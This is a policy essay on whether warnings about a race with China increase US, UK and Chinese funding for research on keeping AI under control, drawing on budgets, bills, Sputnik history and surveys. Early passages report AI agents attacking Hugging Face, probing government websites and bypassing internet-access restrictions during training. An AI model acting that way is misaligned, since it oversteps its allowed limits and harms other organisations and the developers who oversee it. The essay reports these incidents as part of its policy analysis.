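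The pauses that followed fit the theory less well. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

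Companies in a close race paused, which the simplest model does not predict. One possible reason is that they expected much of the harm from another incident to fall on themselves. An agent that attacks another company harms its developer's reputation much more than the reputations of rival developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the harm from a catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because it falls on every competitor whoever causes it. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to their own accidents than of how they would respond to a danger they all shared.

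Controllability research could also affect the pace of a race. If OpenAI needed new safeguards before it could resume training, faster research on safeguards would shorten the pause. The safeguards would make its systems safer, but the shorter pause would bring the next, more capable ones sooner, so the overall effect would depend on how much risk the safeguards removed.

Models differ on whether one company's restraint spreads to others. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, three companies start out going equally fast. If one slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what a company would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time, but each had recently found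 its own models breaking into other organisations' systems, so neither was necessarily responding to the other.

Restraint is also less likely to spread if rivals can't see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose when to stop development for good. If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, development goes further and the risk of disaster rises. OpenAI's August pause had already begun when the company announced it. Research on verification could shorten such delays. Research that reveals how capable a rival is can make a close race more reckless, but verification research would help companies and governments know when they could safely slow down.

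## What governments spend on controllability research, and whether race language raises it

Some advocates expect warnings about China to bring in money for verification and other controllability research. Budgets offer a rough test of that prediction. In July 2025 the Trump administration put a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI plan, so one can compare what the US government funded before and after. Britain has funded similar research with less talk of rivals. China publishes much less, but there is some evidence about who employs and funds its safety researchers.

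### What the budget figures mean

In the United States, the president requests money and Congress may authorise a programme up to some limit. Congress then decides separately how much to appropriate, and the agency can spend only that amount, so an authorisation alone provides no money.

Proposed budgets for CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier AI, are much larger than what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, to fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million a year but withdrew it. The White House requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two officials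 at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated at most $10 million, though NIST gives the figure as $11 million. Quoting Obernolte's $100 million as US spending would therefore overstate it about tenfold.

CAISI also does more testing than research. A test can show that a model fails to shut down when instructed, but researchers still have to work out how to fix that. Testing and research overlap, since researchers have to devise the tests. CAISI's $10 million comes out of at least $55 million that Congress set aside for AI research and measurement at NIST, according to the official statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The larger sum covers many subjects besides control.

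Money for research alone is harder to find. In autumn 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million in grants under a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and another private funder. The grants funded work on ensuring that systems stay safe in conditions not covered in their training.

In May 2017, two months before China published its national AI plan, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a four-year programme on explaining AI decisions. DARPA's later programmes include AI Quantified, which looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and SABER, which attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. None of these is purely a controllability programme, so any figure for the share of their budgets spent on controllability would be a guess.

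Britain has two programmes that are easier to classify. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The original plan works roughly like this:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen there.
2. The AI system proposes what to do and supplies a proof that its proposal keeps the risk below an agreed limit.
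3. A simpler program checks the proof and blocks any proposal that fails.

The method can't protect against a danger the experts left out of the model, and writing a good enough model is a large part of the work.

The other programme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI opened in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers, in grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI and other companies, and about 60 projects had been chosen. The government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI.

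Private donors probably spend more than all these programmes. An October 2026 article in ChinaTalk puts Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. The author expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027, after public share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI make more people rich enough to give.

| Country and programme | Date | Sum | Kind of sum | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
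| US: NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Autumn 2023 | $10.9 million | Grants awarded, with private partners | Research |
| US: NIST's AI work, including CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriated | Measurement and research, much of it not about control |
| US: CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | Testing |
| US: CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested | Testing and some research |
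| US: CAISI | Fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation proposed in a bill | Testing and standards |
| US: DARPA | 2017 onwards | Unknown share of several programmes | – | Research |
| UK: taskforce that became UK AISI | 2023 | £100 million | Announced | Testing and research |
| UK: ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024 | £59 million | Announced, for several years | Research |
| UK: Alignment Project | February 2026 | About £27 million | Committed, partly by companies | Research |
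| China: CnAISDA | Since February 2025 | No budget of its own | – | Representing China abroad |
| China: state laboratories | 2026 | Unknown | – | Research, testing and standards |
| Western philanthropy | 2026 | $250–600 million a year | One author's estimate | All kinds of AI safety work |

These sums should not be added together, because some cover a single year and others several, NIST's total includes CAISI's, and ARIA is among the Alignment Project's backers. Still, the two British research programmes come to about £86 million, or roughly $110 million at $1.30 to the pound, and Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The United States may spend more than the table suggests, because a university team can study interpretability on an ordinary NSF computer science grant with no mention of control.

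The biggest omission is probably what AI companies spend on controlling their own models. They don't routinely publish a figure, and it would be hard to produce one because the same training can make a model both more obedient and more useful. Classified work is also missing. A government would first need companies and its own agencies to count spending in the same way before it could tell whether it was underfunding the field.

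### Who pays for safety research in China

China has little independent funding for AI safety, according to the ChinaTalk article. Its author, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people there who would have liked to work on the subject full-time, but their only options were poorly funded doctorates and a handful of jobs. The article describes worrying about AI as "more of a hobby" in China, whereas it can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London.

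The shortage has more to do with law than with a lack of rich people. China's 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under Communist Party leadership, which favours causes the state already approves of, such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting that share from within China. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

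Safety work therefore falls mainly to state institutions that also do other work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a large ministry think tank. The nearest exception is Shanghai AI Lab, which has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. But it also develops the InternLM family of models, so its safety researchers have to compete with capability work for money and computing power, and outsiders can't infer its safety budget from its size.

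CnAISDA, China's nominal counterpart to UK AISI, adds little to this. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. Using a network also spared the government from choosing one institution to lead the field, as a single national programme would have required.

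These findings do not support the claim that China is ahead. They can't rule out a large secret effort, but such an effort would need researchers, so Chinese graduates who want to work on AI safety would probably find jobs more easily than they do now. A military programme might recruit secretly, however. Salaries are also lower in China, so the same budget would buy more work there.

The $8.2 billion fund that Rosenblatt described would have averaged about $630 million a year over its 13 years, slightly more than the highest estimate for all Western safety philanthropy. An American official who believed this description would think the United States was far behind China in controllability research, although the available evidence suggests that China has barely funded it.

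### What followed the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan opens with a line about the race and also has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. It says that researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a research programme with CAISI and the NSF, that the government's next AI research strategy prioritise the subject, and that agencies invite academics to look for faults in AI systems. It justifies this work by saying that the United States could then make fuller use of AI, and doesn't claim that China is about to solve the problem first.

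The plan includes no funding figure for any of this, and only Congress can appropriate the money. Congress first had the chance to do so in January 2026, when it settled the fiscal 2026 budget. CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The office started under Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its budget stayed flat while its name and the government's language changed from safety to competition.

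Even a flat budget may have been an achievement for race language, since an administration that distrusted talk of AI safety might have closed the institute if it hadn't been presented as a source of American advantage. But ASME, the engineering society, reports in *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* that Congress largely preserved core research funding that year despite the president's proposed cuts, so CAISI might have kept its $10 million under either name.

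The request for fiscal 2027 is better evidence for the advocates. Gates and Szakal explain that raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million would help secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as the Action Plan intended. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so officials evidently thought CAISI deserved more even while most of the agency got less. The request also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that incident can't explain it.

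However, the race language may have followed the decision. An official who had already decided that CAISI needed more staff would naturally explain the increase in words the president liked. The budget shows that race language and a larger request appeared together, but not that one caused the other.

The race also affects what the money would buy. CAISI's tasks under the request include testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, examining Chinese models for vulnerabilities, and assessing the state of AI progress. The request leaves room for research with companies but doesn't mention interpretability or methods for keeping a model under control. Studying Chinese models' weaknesses is useful for competing with China, but it does little to help an American company that has lost control of its own agents.

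In April 2026, before the House drafted its version of the budget, 26 organisations wrote to the members in charge. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for more money for NIST and CAISI, including for work on interpretability, to maintain "the United States' edge". Signatories included safety groups such as FAR.AI, two universities and the software company Workday. The letter is a nearly pure example of using race language to seek funding for controllability research.

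The House Appropriations Committee's bill in May would have cut NIST's laboratories to $725.4 million, slightly below even the president's request. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) puts the bill's cut to science agencies at 31 per cent. Yet in its summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the committee says the bill "invests in efforts to counter Communist China". Its members clearly cared about competition with China but did not conclude that they should spend more on NIST. The totals don't show what they intended for CAISI, which might have got its increase while other laboratories lost money.

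The Senate proposed more money for science overall, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies research on AI, quantum information and weather as a way to enhance American competitiveness. The committee's most direct race language is about landing on the Moon, which is much easier to recognise than success at alignment. Its summary of the same bill proposes $24.9 billion for NASA and says this would position the United States to "win the race against China to the Moon".

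None of the extra money had arrived by early December. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a temporary measure was keeping spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. Negotiators were discussing an extension into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It is also unconfirmed whether DARPA has started the programme the Action Plan recommended, or how much funding the programme has.

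MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is about 1,600 times its request for CAISI. It may get only a little of this, because the money was part of a $350 billion package and the House's budget resolution allowed the relevant committee only $60 billion over ten years. But the request gives some idea of what a government that believes it is in a race wants to buy.

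An advocate might do better to ask for a share of that infrastructure than for a separate programme. If Congress approved the full $46 billion and reserved 1 per cent for controllability research, researchers would get $460 million, more than 16 times the CAISI request. But harm from the rest of the computing power could outweigh the benefit, as it could with Rosenblatt's data centres on federal land.

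### What supporters of the House bills said

Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent in law passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026. In committee, he offered an amendment to give the office $100 million a year, arguing that it would have too many responsibilities for $20 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, though the committee's chairman and its leading Democrat both wanted more than $20 million.

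A month later, at a hearing in the week that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte said that the "loss of control" underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reports. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the office could use more resources, because good testers could easily earn more in industry. Obernolte had wanted $100 million before the attack, but the attack gave other members a reason to accept that figure. In these exchanges he defended the larger budget by citing the office's work and the incident, and did not mention China.

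The bill was one of eleven AI measures that had left committee by mid-September without reaching the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them with other AI legislation for a vote in December. Bills will expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Accounts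 of the bill don't mention research grants, so it would affect controllability research through what companies spend to pass review.

Accidents were prominent in the case for this bill too. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he was worried about AI systems pursuing objectives their operators did not intend. He said the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. In response, he planned a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese ones on safety measures, testing and verification.

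The bill's future was uncertain by December. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

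Some legislators combine the two kinds of argument. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. Its appeal to American leadership is milder than race framing.

### The defence bill

Race language succeeded most clearly in the annual defence authorisation bill, where it helped to restrict exports. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills that would limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Supporters talked openly about China, and they were also angry at how the administration had policed Nvidia's sales there. Nvidia had got a similar measure removed the year before.

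The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the full Senate never took up its own. Negotiators expected to release a compromise within days, but until then nobody outside the talks could say whether it contained anything for controllability research. The House's separate defence spending bill gives priority to munitions, space, nuclear weapons, ships and autonomous systems, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Pentagon could choose to spend some of the money for autonomous systems on making them reliable.

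Export controls do not fund controllability research, but someone who shares Amodei's view of the lead could still count them as a gain.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. Rosa DeLauro, who received the April letter as the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, is in line to chair the committee. If the 2027 budget is still unsettled by then, her committee will help decide how much funding CAISI gets. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier AI safety, which would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

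### Britain's reasons for paying

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million, a large sum by the standards of the field, to its new taskforce. It also invited China to the AI safety summit it held at Bletchley Park that November. Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and talks more about crime, national security and economic growth. When it launched the Alignment Project later that year, it argued that AI systems must still do what people want as they become more capable.

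British ministers did care about competition. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in AI safety, and Peter Kyle, technology secretary when the Alignment Project began, had said that democracies should lead in AI. But neither needed to claim that China was about to solve alignment first. Britain is therefore a counterexample to the claim that governments will fund this research only if they fear losing a race.

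The British case is weaker evidence that race language makes no difference. Britain has fewer frontier companies than the United States and much less money to spend on computing power, so a government that wanted influence over AI had good reason to fund safety, where a few tens of millions of pounds can make a country important. An American official with the same ambition could invest in chips instead. Britain also had officials and advisers who took loss of control seriously before the funding began, and they may have mattered more than any public argument.

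### What happened after Sputnik

The best-known case of a rival's success increasing American research funding followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The NSF's annual budget rose from about $40 million to about $134 million within two years. Congress created NASA in 1958, and the Defense Department founded the agency that became DARPA. In September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over several years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

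A race can benefit fields with little direct connection to the rival's achievement, as the money for languages and loans shows. This is encouraging for controllability research, which is also not what most politicians picture when they think about beating China.

But historian Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981) describes how supporters of federal aid to education used the crisis to pass a law they had wanted for years. Earlier bills had failed amid disputes over racial segregation, religious schools and federal control. Wayne Urban's *More Than Science and Sputnik* (2010) also traces the act to plans that predate the launch, in Congress and in Eisenhower's own administration. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, later told the Senate's historian that putting "defense" in the title was his idea. He considered it a terrible name for an education law, but it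 worked because it made the bill hard to attack.

The education act is better evidence that race language can raise money than anything in the recent AI budgets, because advocates pursued the same cause with and without it. Proposals for federal aid had failed repeatedly before Sputnik, but one passed within a year of it. Advocates of controllability research might therefore prepare a programme, with a budget and an agency to run it, before the next alarm. Rosenblatt and Berg's request names no sum, and a sympathetic senator would still have to write much of the proposal.

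The comparison with Sputnik fails in an important respect, because China has no comparable achievement in controlling AI. Anyone with a radio could hear Sputnik, and it was plainly something the Soviet Union had done and the United States hadn't. The event of 2026 that most resembled Sputnik was the attack on Hugging Face, which also surprised people and was easy to understand, but American agents carried it out. The attack frightened Congress about control but revealed nothing about China, which may be why Obernolte could appeal to it without invoking a rival.

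Sputnik also had harmful effects that advocates of race language should consider. It fed a belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. Politicians campaigned on this "missile gap" for years, and it helped justify a large expansion of the American arsenal. Much of the money this false belief brought in went to weapons that made the Soviet Union feel less safe.

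### Public opinion and race framing

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They randomly divided people into four groups. One read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Everyone then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and with cooperating with China to avoid an arms race.

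The message about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. The warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and many saw no conflict between them.

This result is discouraging for advocates who want to use race language, but far from decisive. Respondents may have already heard that America should beat China, so hearing it again changed nothing. The survey was also done before most people had used a chatbot, and Zhang and Dafoe asked about weapons and cooperation rather than research on keeping AI under control. Legislators may respond differently from voters, since they hear from companies and agencies that will compete for the money.

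Recent evidence of public concern is stronger but no more specific. In an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity bills and land. Voters with those concerns may have no opinion about interpretability.

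A better experiment would describe one programme, say $100 million a year for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and vary only the reason given for it. Some people would read that China might get there first, some that American agents had attacked another company, and some that firms neglect the work. They would then divide a fixed budget between this programme, computing power, weapons and export enforcement. The main risk for advocates is that a warning about China persuades people to spend more, but on something else, and asking only whether people approved of the programme would not detect this.
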